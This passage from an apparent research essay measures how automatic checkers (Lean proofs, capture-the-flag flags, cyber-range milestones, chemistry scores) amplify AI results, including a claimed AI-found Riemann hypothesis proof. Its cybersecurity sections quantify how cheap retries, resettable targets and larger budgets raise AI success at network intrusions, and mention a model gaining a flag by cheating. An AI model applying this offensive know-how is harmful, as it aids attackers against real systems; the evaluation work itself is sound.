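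Training and scaffolding may explain why repair did better in the other two studies. The OProver models were trained to revise failed proofs, and VERITAS builds on the steps that Lean has accepted. Li and Li gave their models no such training and showed them whole failed proofs. An evaluator who finds little benefit from feedback with a simple scaffold therefore can't assume that a more skilled user would also get little benefit.

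### Local errors and wrong strategies

Yuan and colleagues returned Lean's error messages to two models for up to three turns, while keeping the total number of attempts fixed, and both models improved. The messages helped most with local errors, such as faulty syntax, but did not reliably fix a proof with the wrong strategy. The proofs that still failed tended to do so for other reasons, such as applying a theorem incorrectly or never reaching the required conclusion.

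Agents that could also search Mathlib and inspect files solved more problems. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4, found proofs for 21 problems that GPT-5.4 had not solved by itself. Most of the agents' successful proofs were short, and only seven of Codex's built a chain of three or more intermediate results. Codex seems to have been most useful when the model could find the main idea but had difficulty expressing it in Lean. None of the systems tested solved any topology problems.

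Requiring a formal proof can also hide a model's mathematical ability. GPT-5.4 proved only 11 percent of the formal theorems, but it answered 64 percent of the questions when it could give the result in ordinary mathematical language. The questions covered only some of the problems, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Even so, Lean cannot identify a model's good ideas if the model fails to write them in Lean.

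### Search guided by a score

A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, but a scoring program gives a number, so a search can build on partial progress. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, was an early success with this kind of search. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points that can be chosen from a grid with three positions in each direction so that no three lie on a line. Lines may wrap around the edges of the grid.

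A person supplied a scoring program and a simple starting program. A language model wrote new programs for constructing sets of points. FunSearch ran each one, discarded those that crashed or broke the rules, and scored the rest by the size of the set. It then prompted the model with some of the better programs to get a new one, and repeated this many times. In eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points, FunSearch found a valid set of 512. The largest previously known set had 496.

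Checking the set is easy. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program has only 130,816 pairs to examine. This check shows that a set of 512 points exists, but showing that no larger set exists would require a proof.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends the method to longer programs and uses stronger models. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem, AlphaEvolve did worse when it gave the model the same initial program every time instead of letting it build on earlier results. Li and Li's models, by contrast, did worse when they built on earlier work. A likely reason for the difference is that AlphaEvolve's scores show which earlier attempts are worth building on, while a failed proof may contain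 nothing useful.

Scoring programs and proof checkers can also work together. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes how mathematicians applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most and improved on it for several. In some cases, the team passed its findings to a second system, which wrote a general proof, and a third system translated that proof into Lean. According to a timeline on the Lean project's website, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof Nexus in May 2026, along with its proofs of nine problems posed by Paul Erdős. Measuring amplification from such a count also requires the number of problems the system tried and the number the same model could solve without the loop.

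### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The release had no accompanying paper and consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines in total (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

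The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on all four of Buzzard's questions. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, from work that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts had examined it carefully. Alpöge and Claude therefore could not choose a convenient wording. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, including con-leche, then accepted an exported copy of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not have affected.

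Checking the proof took far less time than finding it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists one independent checker that went through the full export in less than 28 minutes. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the discovery that runs from 6 October to 16 November.

The checks establish that the theorem is true, but they do not make the argument understandable. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of AI models. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other statements but does not prove any of them outright, so readers must still rely on the Lean code for those parts.

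Alpöge contributed much more than a prompt. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied many of the later steps, including the length of a chain of constructions used in the argument. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Torres cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted this long, expert-guided effort with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

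The case shows that an expert, a strong model and a proof checker can together solve a problem that had been unsolved for more than 160 years, but not how much the checker contributed. Amplification depends on the success rates with and without the checker, and a single success is not enough to estimate either. Measuring amplification would require many runs with the same model and guidance, some with access to Lean during the work and some without.

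The finished code also does not record failed attempts. A proof found on the third attempt could be identical to one found on the three-millionth, though they would imply very different chances of success per attempt. Public reports are further biased because people announce the famous problems they have solved more often than the ones on which the same procedure failed.

Researchers may not be able to run a clean comparison on the Riemann hypothesis now, since future models could learn the proof from their training data. They could instead choose a list of unsolved problems in advance, give each arm the same budget and amount of expert help, and report every failure.

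## Cybersecurity: flags, crashes and test ranges

In computer security, as in formal mathematics, a program can often check within seconds whether an attempt has worked. But the signals it uses prove less than a proof checker does, and some exist only in tests. Unlike a mathematician, who can always submit another proof, an attacker may also get only one chance.

### What counts as success

Three main kinds of evidence are used to score cybersecurity tests. In a capture-the-flag task, the evidence is a piece of hidden text, called the flag, that the model has to find. In tests of finding software flaws, the evidence is often a crash, which a monitoring program detects when the model's input makes the target fail. On a cyber range, a simulated network of computers, the evidence is a record of milestones such as reaching a particular machine. AISI arranges the milestones on its ranges in sequence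 and counts how many steps a model completes, so a run that stalls halfway still produces a useful result.

Outside a test, an attacker may not have these signals. Companies don't plant flags for intruders to find, and only the people who run a range can see its milestone count. A real intruder has to judge success by its consequences, such as being able to open files that were previously off limits. Crashes are easier to observe, since anyone with a copy of a program can run it and see whether it fails.

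### Why a fresh start matters

Boyi Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, argue that security tasks suit verifier loops unusually well because success is usually obvious and often profitable. How much an attacker can gain also depends on whether the environment can be reset, which they call "non-stateful". An attacker can reset a copy of a program on their own computer, but not a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords, because each failure there changes what they can do next.

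Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 5 percent chance of success. In a resettable environment, 20 attempts give a 64 percent chance of at least one success. If the attacker cannot reset the environment and each failure has a 50 percent chance of getting them shut out, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 9.5 percent, even if the attacker planned unlimited attempts. If only one failure in ten gets them shut out, it is about 34 percent. Being shut out lowers the chance of success by preventing further attempts. A better verifier would not help, because the attacker already recognises success perfectly in all three cases.

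Attackers who expect only one chance therefore need to raise their success rate beforehand, for example by practising on similar targets. If they can build a faithful copy of the target, they can practise part of the attack repeatedly, resetting the copy after each attempt.

### A 40 percent gain for under $36

Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker with a small budget could improve a model's results. They gave an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high school students. With one attempt per task, it solved 58 percent on average. They then allowed eight hours of computing, costing less than $36, on an H100 data-centre chip, without help from a human expert or a stronger model. The best method raised the success rate by more than 40 percent relative to the baseline, from 58 percent to above 81 percent.

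Attempts were cheap enough that the budget paid for up to 33 at every task, at about a dollar for each pass through all 36 tasks. Retries that drew on earlier failures did better than plain repetition, unlike most of the repair attempts in Verma's and Li and Li's experiments. Longer attempts also helped, but only up to a point, because the agent often got stuck repeating itself. Improving the agent before the attack used so much of the budget that it left enough for at most three further attempts. An attacker with little money therefore gained most from methods that need a resettable environment.

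The comparison does not isolate the verifier's effect. The baseline counts a single attempt, while the results for resettable environments count a task as solved if any of several attempts finds the flag, so some increase comes from repetition alone. A program also confirmed correct flags in every condition, so the experiment cannot show how well an attacker would have done without that confirmation.

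The size of the gain is also uncertain. Each of the 36 tasks accounts for almost three percentage points of the score, and the researchers' error margins cover differences between runs but not the choice of tasks. The model is long out of date, and a current one would start much closer to a perfect score on problems written for teenagers. The finding most likely to carry over is that spending a few dollars can change a score substantially when attempts are cheap and the model succeeds on some of them.

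### How far larger budgets go

Evaluators can also use a larger budget for longer runs. AISI and Irregular published their study of larger budgets in March 2026, covering models released up to November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve about 8 percent of AISI's tasks. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular instead limited each run to 1,000 turns, and its costs ranged from under a dollar on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few of the hardest.

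AISI's success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI illustrates this with a model that solves 5 percent of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in budget, or between four and five doublings, so each doubling adds about five points. Each further gain of five points requires doubling the budget again, but at these prices a determined attacker could afford several more doublings.

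The newer models kept improving at budgets where the older ones gained much less. A limit chosen by testing last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's. AISI cautions that it could not fully separate the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software, and that its samples were too small for precise success rates.

To help evaluators choose a limit, Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For example, if $2 runs succeed 4 percent of the time, $10 runs 30 percent and $40 runs 40 percent, the costs per success are $50, about $33 and $100. The cost is high for very short runs because they rarely finish, and for very long runs because the extra spending mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success on difficult tasks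 falls and then rises as runs get longer.

The cost per success is also what an attacker should expect to spend to get a first success, if they have a reliable verifier and can start each attempt afresh.

### From partial progress to complete attacks

Capture-the-flag tasks are separate puzzles, whereas a real intrusion requires many steps in a row. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. They used two ranges, the 32-step company network called The Last Ones and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

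Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off, and required no special skill from the person running the model. The 59 percent is evidently a relative gain, because 59 percentage points would be about 19 extra steps on The Last Ones, where even the best single run completed only 22. Newer models also did better at a fixed budget. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps.

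Within months, models were finishing both ranges. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the industrial range in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview had also completed it three times.

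Repeated runs make a large difference at success rates like these. If the earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeds 30 percent of the time, it has a 66 percent chance of at least one success in three independent runs, slightly better than the newer version's 60 percent chance in a single run. With five runs, the earlier version's chance rises to 83 percent. These figures are rough, since three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

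The price of a run also varies between models. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a range test of 100 million tokens: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, so an attacker could get similar results for about half the price. One Opus run costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs, and whether those 71 runs beat the Opus run depends on how often DeepSeek succeeds in a single run.

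### Zero Energy

By the end of 2026, the strongest models no longer needed repeated runs even on AISI's hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route deliberately left for the attacker, so the models had to find their own. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and expected it to remain difficult for some time.

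| Model | Successful runs | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The fastest run took the five hours in the title and cost about $50. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

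Further runs on this range can add little for the two Astra models. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so a second run could still help somewhat, but the results rule out gains as large as those from repeated runs on The Last Ones a few months earlier.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

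Trial and error may still matter a great deal within each run. Thesis9 quotes AISI's description of the Astra models' work as "original and experimental security research", in which they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. Over 15 or 40 hours, a model can fail at many small steps and recover from each. A count of successful runs does not measure how much this trial and error contributes, because every run includes it.

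The test conditions favoured such persistence. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to watch for intruders and respond to them. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The range was smaller than most company networks, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a model that passes a test might also have passed a harder one.

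Other tests still leave room for higher scores. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100 percent on separate network-attack challenges but only 52 percent on evasion, almost unchanged from GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. Evasion largely determines whether an attacker on a defended network gets another try after a mistake. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on a benchmark called ExploitBench but 39 percent on a version rebuilt from software flaws of the previous three months. An evaluator who used only the original benchmark would conclude that repeated attempts added nothing, but only because the score could not go any higher.

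### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. AISLE, a security company that runs its own AI system for finding and fixing such flaws, replied that the model deserved less of the credit. Stanislav Fort, its founder and chief scientist, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the lasting advantage lies in the system built around a model to decide where to look and filter out mistakes.

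Fort gave small, cheap models the code behind some of Anthropic's best-known examples. All eight models found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. Their results differed sharply on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system. Only one model explained it fully, and another classified the code as secure.

The small models didn't have to find the relevant code because Fort had already isolated it, whereas Anthropic's model had worked through large collections of files. Fort acknowledged this limitation and wrote that the tests did not show that small models could discover and exploit the flaws from start to finish. But Fort argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search to the relevant code.

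Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the narrowing mattered. Five models, three of them leading commercial ones, each had eight tries at the same two flaws. Given the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, the best model named it as the main problem in two of eight tries. The three commercial models recognised the flaw in all eight tries when they received only the relevant function, although none described it fully. For the OpenBSD flaw, the models named the right function as the main problem in only one of 40 tries on the whole file. Isolating the relevant code therefore accounts for a good part of the models' success.

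A second objection concerned false alarms. After a reader found that a small model still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the corrected code, Fort tested six models three times each on both versions. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code. If a model raised false alarms at that rate on ordinary code, and one function in a thousand had a serious flaw, only about one alert in 670 would be genuine. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a corrected function still looks much like a flawed one, but even a far lower rate would produce many more false alerts than genuine ones.

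AISLE replied in a second post, *System Over Model*. In it, Fort described a simple scanner that passes every file in a project to a cheap model and then has models review each suspected flaw. Three of the small models appear in both posts, which allows a rough comparison on the FreeBSD flaw.

| Model | Isolated function: flaw found | Isolated function: corrected code passed | Whole file with review: flaw found | Whole file with review: corrected code passed |
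|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Across the three models, false alarms fell from four in nine runs to one in nine, while detections fell from nine to six. The scanner had the harder task of reading whole files, so the review stage may not have caused all the missed detections. The false-alarm count is also lenient, because it leaves out mistaken reports of other flaws in the same file.

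Fort then ran the scanner on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, without telling it where to look. Hundreds of suspected flaws passed the review. Fort examined only the 30 to 40 highest-ranked, with the help of coding assistants, and reports that a number of them were real. FreeBSD's maintainer for the affected component had confirmed at least one by the time the post was published. All the work described in the post cost less than $100 in model fees.

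The new finds are better evidence than the replayed examples, because nobody could have adjusted the scanner to fit flaws that were still unknown. They show that cheap models can find real flaws even when nobody has isolated the code for them. But Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 candidates were false, and nobody checked the hundreds below them. The scanner also reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

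All parties to the dispute have a commercial interest in it. AISLE benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than access to a restricted model, and Anthropic benefits if they believe that access matters more. Semgrep also makes security tools, and it welcomed its own finding that filtering code by conventional methods before the model reads it improves results. Neither AISLE nor Semgrep ran Mythos Preview, so their experiments cannot show how much better or worse it would have performed in a different system.

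They also provide little evidence about automatic verifiers. AISLE's scanner never runs the code it examines. Language models review the suspected flaws, and people make the final judgement. According to Fort, Anthropic's system lets the model test its ideas and uses crashes as confirmation. Semgrep points out that requiring a working exploit would confirm that a flaw is real but would also reject any real flaw that the model failed to exploit. In the earlier formula, such a verifier has a very low false-positive rate, f, but may accept only a small share, s, of the correct answers.

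### Crashes that do not reveal a flaw

Even a genuine crash can be misleading. Programmers look for flaws by fuzzing, which means running a program on many random or altered inputs and watching for failures. If the inputs enter the program as a user's would, a crash usually indicates a real bug. But to reach code deep inside a large program, a tester may run a single internal function on its own, and that function may crash on an input that the rest of the program would have blocked.

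Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseCrashReducer*, studied this problem in a Google system that uses language models to write such tests. On 1,555 functions from 336 open-source projects, the system produced 4,835 crashes, and its own agents marked about 70 percent of them as false. This share of crashes is not the verifier's false-positive rate, which would also require a count of the harmless inputs that caused no crash.

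The researchers added a second agent to check whether each crash could occur in normal use of the whole program. It rejected 57 to 65 percent of the crashes that an earlier agent had attributed to real errors. Someone who trusted the earlier agent alone would have sent maintainers many more reports, and most of the additional ones would probably have been worthless.

These percentages rest on language models' judgements, which were often unreliable. When the researchers read 20 of the second agent's analyses, they considered only 10 reliable, four of which concerned real bugs. In a separate test on 200 crashes, the agent reached the same conclusion in all three runs for only 68 percent of them. The true share of false crashes could be well above or below the reported figure, and the agent may have discarded some real bugs.

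Wei and colleagues describe cybersecurity tasks as having perfect verifiers. This is nearly true of a flag, unless the model obtained it by cheating, but much less so of a crash in an isolated function. A crash in a complete program is stronger evidence, but it does not show whether an attacker could do anything useful with it.

### Why the verifier's own contribution is hard to measure

Several of these studies report large gains, but none changes access to an automatic verifier while keeping everything else the same.

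| Source | What differed between conditions | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Number and length of attempts; changes to the agent | The combined effect of extra computing and confirmed flags |
| AISI and Irregular | Token or turn budget; model | The effect of longer runs |
| Folkerts and colleagues | Token budget; model | Progress through a range |
| AISI on Zero Energy | Model | Whether a run completes the range |
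| Fort | Model | Detection of known flaws within one scanner |
| Semgrep | Amount of code shown; model | The effect of narrowing the search |
| Amusuo and colleagues | An extra check on crashes | How many crash reports the check removes |

Amusuo and colleagues come closest because they altered the checking, but they counted the reports it removed, not the real bugs a user would have found with and without it. McFadyen and colleagues switched correctness feedback on and off, but only outside cybersecurity.

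One reason for the gap is that evaluators cannot easily hide every sign of success from the model. They can withhold the message that a flag is correct, but the model may recognise the flag anyway, because many competitions use a fixed format. A model that runs a program can see it crash, and one that breaks into a machine can see that it now has access. Removing these signals would also remove information the model needs to do the task. The official confirmation may therefore add little to some tasks and a great deal to others, particularly those where a wrong answer looks just like a right one. Wei and colleagues' results do not show how much of the gain of at least 23 points came from the flag checker and how much from more computing.

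## Chemistry: rule checks, simulators and laboratory tests

Chemists can't test a proposed molecule as quickly as an attacker can test an attack on a copy of a program. A computer can rule out many bad molecules in seconds, but confirming that one works requires a laboratory and usually takes days or weeks. A 2022 publication warned that molecule generators with automatic scoring could be used for harmful purposes as well as beneficial ones. The usefulness of such a generator depends largely on how well its automatic score predicts laboratory results.

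### From well-formed structures to confirmed results

Chemists use four main kinds of check on a model's proposals.

| Check | What a pass establishes | Typical cost | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The text describes a molecule that obeys basic rules, such as how many bonds each atom can form | Well under a second | Whether anyone can make the molecule, and whether it is useful |
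| Proposed reaction step | A rule or trained model rates the step as plausible | Seconds to minutes | Whether the reaction works with real ingredients |
| Calculated property | A predicted value meets a target | A fraction of a second to days | Whether the real molecule has that value |
| Laboratory test | The substance behaved as required in the experiment | Days to weeks, plus materials and labour | Whether the result holds under other conditions |

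Even the structure check removes many proposals. Language models usually write molecules as strings of letters and symbols, and a single misplaced character can make a string invalid. *Closed-Loop Molecular Inverse Design with Semantic LLM Surrogates* (2026) found high rates of invalid strings when models wrote molecules without software to constrain their output.

Later checks tend to be both more reliable and more expensive because they account for more of what affects the outcome. A structure check covers only atoms and bonds. Docking, a common calculation in drug design, estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. According to *MolLingo* (2026), its docking program does not account for the protein's flexibility, the surrounding solvent or entropy. More detailed simulations can include some of these, but they take longer. A laboratory test includes all of them, along with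 influences nobody has thought to model. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025), in *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, call these influences "hidden variables" and give the example of seasonal changes in laboratory conditions. They add that chemists also rely on practical knowledge they cannot easily put into words, so a program is unlikely to contain it.

Passing an early check is weak evidence that a candidate will work in the laboratory, because most candidates that fail there also pass the check. Suppose that 1 percent of a model's candidates would work, and that a structure check accepts all of these and 90 percent of the rest. By the earlier formula for accepted answers, only 1.1 percent of the accepted candidates would work. If a property calculation then accepts every working candidate and half of the others, the share rises to 2.2 percent. A chemist would still have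 to test about 45 candidates for each one that works.

A calculation also needs a clear target. In *MolDesignBench*, Jeong, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave six language-model agents 2,000 molecular design tasks and judged the results by calculated properties. The agents had 17 chemistry tools, including one that could compute every property used in the benchmark, yet the best agent succeeded on only about 43 percent of the tasks. One difficulty was that the instructions described some requirements in words, as a chemist's project brief might, and the agents had to work out the numbers. Another was that a tenth of the tasks had requirements that no molecule could meet, and the agents often failed to notice. In a real project, someone might then pay to test a molecule that could not meet the brief.

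### Planning how to make a molecule

Retrosynthesis means planning a synthesis backwards. The planner starts with the desired molecule, finds simpler molecules that could react to form it, and repeats this step until every starting material can be bought. A program can easily check whether a plan ends in purchasable materials, but passing that check does not show that the reactions would work.

The system in *DeepRetro* (Sathyanarayana, Hiremath and colleagues, 2025) first tries a conventional planning program. If that fails, a language model proposes one step at a time, and software checks each proposal for impossible structures, unstable molecules and signs that the model has invented something. In a test of single steps on 250 known reactions, the best version named exactly the recorded ingredients in 44 percent of cases, compared with 42 percent for ASKCOS, an established planning program.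 This measure can understate the system's ability, since a molecule can often be made from several good sets of ingredients and the record lists only one.

A complete plan counted as a success if it ended in purchasable materials. DeepRetro succeeded on 183 of 190 molecules, and the strongest baseline, a program called PDVN, succeeded on 177. However, that version of DeepRetro used a different reaction database from PDVN. With the same database as PDVN, DeepRetro's best result was 174, so the language model and its checks may not account for the advantage. The researchers also did not compare DeepRetro with and without its checks, which would have measured the checks' contribution directly.

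DeepRetro's five case studies involved much more human help. The molecules were complex natural products. Each took 6 to 14 runs, and chemists guided some of the critical steps. The researchers judged the plans by reading them. Two of the routes appeared to be new, but the case studies do not show how often the system would find a workable route without an expert.

*ReTRACE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by scoring whole plans during the search. A language model calls several programs that propose reaction steps, receives scores for its draft plans and can go back to revise a weak part. The paper compares this system with Retro*, a conventional search program, and with OpenAI's general-purpose agent Codex. The table gives the share of molecules for which each system's first-choice plan passed an audit.

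| System | 190 difficult molecules | 141 molecules from a 2025 medicinal-chemistry journal | 30 recently approved medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retro* | 73.7% | 80.9% | 53.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.1% | 40.4% | 30.0% |
| ReTRACE with GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.8% | 75.9% | 76.7% |
| ReTRACE with GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 99.3% | 96.7% |

With the same model, ReTRACE did 34 to 47 percentage points better than Codex. This gain is not due to feedback alone, because ReTRACE also had specialised chemistry programs and a longer time limit. Changing the model from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra added another 20 to 32 points. With the older model, ReTRACE's first-choice plans did worse than those of Retro* on two of the three sets.

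Xie and colleagues measured the effect of the scores more directly by removing them from a version that used Claude Opus 4.8. On the 190 difficult molecules, the share of first-choice plans that passed fell from 70.0 to 52.1 percent, but the share of molecules with at least one acceptable plan among the top ten fell only from 87.4 to 86.8 percent. The scores therefore mainly helped the system rank good plans first, rather than find them.

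Giving the model more time and more queries did not help either. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the top ten plans included an acceptable one for 80.0 percent of the difficult molecules on the smallest budget, 82.6 percent on the middle one and 82.1 percent on the largest.

These results depend on the audit, which uses a program and a language model rather than a reference answer or an experiment. The program first checks the structures and the basic form of the plan. The language model then looks for steps that would fail, and if it finds any, a fresh session of the same model produces arguments that they could work. The audit agreed with a chemist on 57 of 59 plans. That is encouraging, but the chemist could see the audit's verdicts before judging, and the plans covered only six molecules.

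The audit was much stricter than a check for purchasable materials. On the approved medicines, Retro* completed a plan for 86.7 percent of the molecules, but 53.3 percent passed the audit. GPT-5.6 Sol returned at least one plan for every difficult molecule, but 40 percent of its 1,250 plans failed the audit. Many of the failed plans had a step where carbon atoms appeared or vanished without explanation, or where the product had the wrong structure.

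Agreement between the programs that propose steps was a useful early sign of quality. The audit rejected 28.6 percent of the steps proposed by only one program, but 1.8 percent of those proposed by two. Automatic scoring can also reject valid reactions. The model that rated each step's feasibility sometimes scored textbook reactions near zero when they were unlike its training data, so the researchers added a language-model review that could correct such mistakes.

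Xie and colleagues tested ReTRACE's plans for two molecules in the laboratory. Chemists made both molecules, but only after revising the plans. For one, they protected a part of the molecule that would otherwise have reacted at the wrong time, and moved a late step to the beginning. For the other, they kept most of the sequence and changed some of the ingredients. The experiments show that ReTRACE can give chemists a useful starting point but, as the researchers acknowledge, do not measure how often its plans would work as written.

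### A bare score or a full explanation

In the planning experiments, the model received scores for its draft plans. *Closing the Prior-Posterior Loop* (Gong, Qiu and Tang, 2026) tested whether a model does better when it also receives the physical details behind a score. The task was to design a molecule with a chosen energy gap, a property that affects how a material absorbs and emits light. A language model proposed molecules in batches of 20, and a quick calculation selected five from each batch for a more detailed calculation.

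In two of the four conditions, the model received feedback from the detailed calculation. One gave it only the energy gap, and the other added further results, such as the distribution of electric charge. In both conditions, the model also had a database of known molecules. In the other two, it received no feedback and had the database in only one. The table shows the median distance from the target across three runs, in electronvolts (eV).

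| Target gap | Full explanation | Gap only | No feedback, with database | No feedback, no database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 eV | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| 4.0 eV | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 3.0 eV | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.126 | 0.007 |
| 2.0 eV | 0.013 | 0.063 | 0.273 | 0.155 |

Gong and colleagues consider an error of up to 0.10 eV tolerable for applications such as solar cells. Both kinds of feedback kept the typical error below that limit on all four targets. Feedback helped most at 2.0 eV, where neither condition without it met the limit. At 3.0 eV, the model did almost as well with no help as with the full explanation. The database made the results worse at that target, probably because it contained only small molecules, which seldom have such a narrow gap.

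The advantage of a full explanation over a bare score is less certain. The full explanation gave a smaller typical error on every target, but the best single run at both 3.0 and 2.0 eV used the bare score. Three runs are too few to show which is better. The bare score was enough for a user who only needs to be within 0.10 eV of the target.

All these errors are distances from a calculated value, and no laboratory measured the molecules. According to Gong and colleagues, the type of calculation they used typically differs from more accurate methods by 0.2 to 0.5 eV. A molecule whose calculated value almost exactly matches the target could therefore miss it in reality by several times the tolerable error.

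A further experiment shows that such precision can be misleading, because a loop's best reported results can come from its least accurate verifier. The researchers replaced the detailed calculation with a less accurate one that needed less computation, and the typical error at 2.0 eV fell from 0.013 to 0.0003 eV. The molecules were no better, but the simpler method gave more consistent feedback, so the model could match its predictions to that feedback more closely. The detailed procedure relied on a learned correction that worked poorly on larger molecules, which made its feedback harder to follow.

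*Closed-Loop Molecular Inverse Design with Semantic LLM Surrogates* also found a benefit from repeated scoring. With three different language models, loops that refined earlier molecules generally did better than a single round of generation. Results also improved when the loops chose at random which earlier molecules to build on, so part of the gain probably came from having more attempts.

### What happens when the laboratory is part of the loop

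A few research groups have given AI systems laboratory results between attempts. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google project that designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a particular protein. The targets were thrombin, which helps blood to clot, and myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. In each of three rounds, AI agents proposed about 1,000 strands, a laboratory tested them together, and the agents used the results to design the next set. The table gives the share of new designs that bound to their target.

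| Target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0% | 26.0% | 42.1% |
| Myoglobin | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |

The laboratory results revealed faults that the agents could then correct. The first thrombin designs failed because the working part of each strand stuck to other sequences that the test required. In the second round for myoglobin, the agents relied heavily on one type of folded structure. Tests showed that 72 of 89 binders also stuck to other proteins, and the agents switched to other structures in the third round.

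Laboratory feedback does not explain the whole improvement, because a general system produced the first set of designs and a specialised one with more tools produced the next two. Random strands never bound in any round, so the test had not simply become easier to pass. But no group of agents continued without laboratory results, so the experiment cannot show how much those results added.

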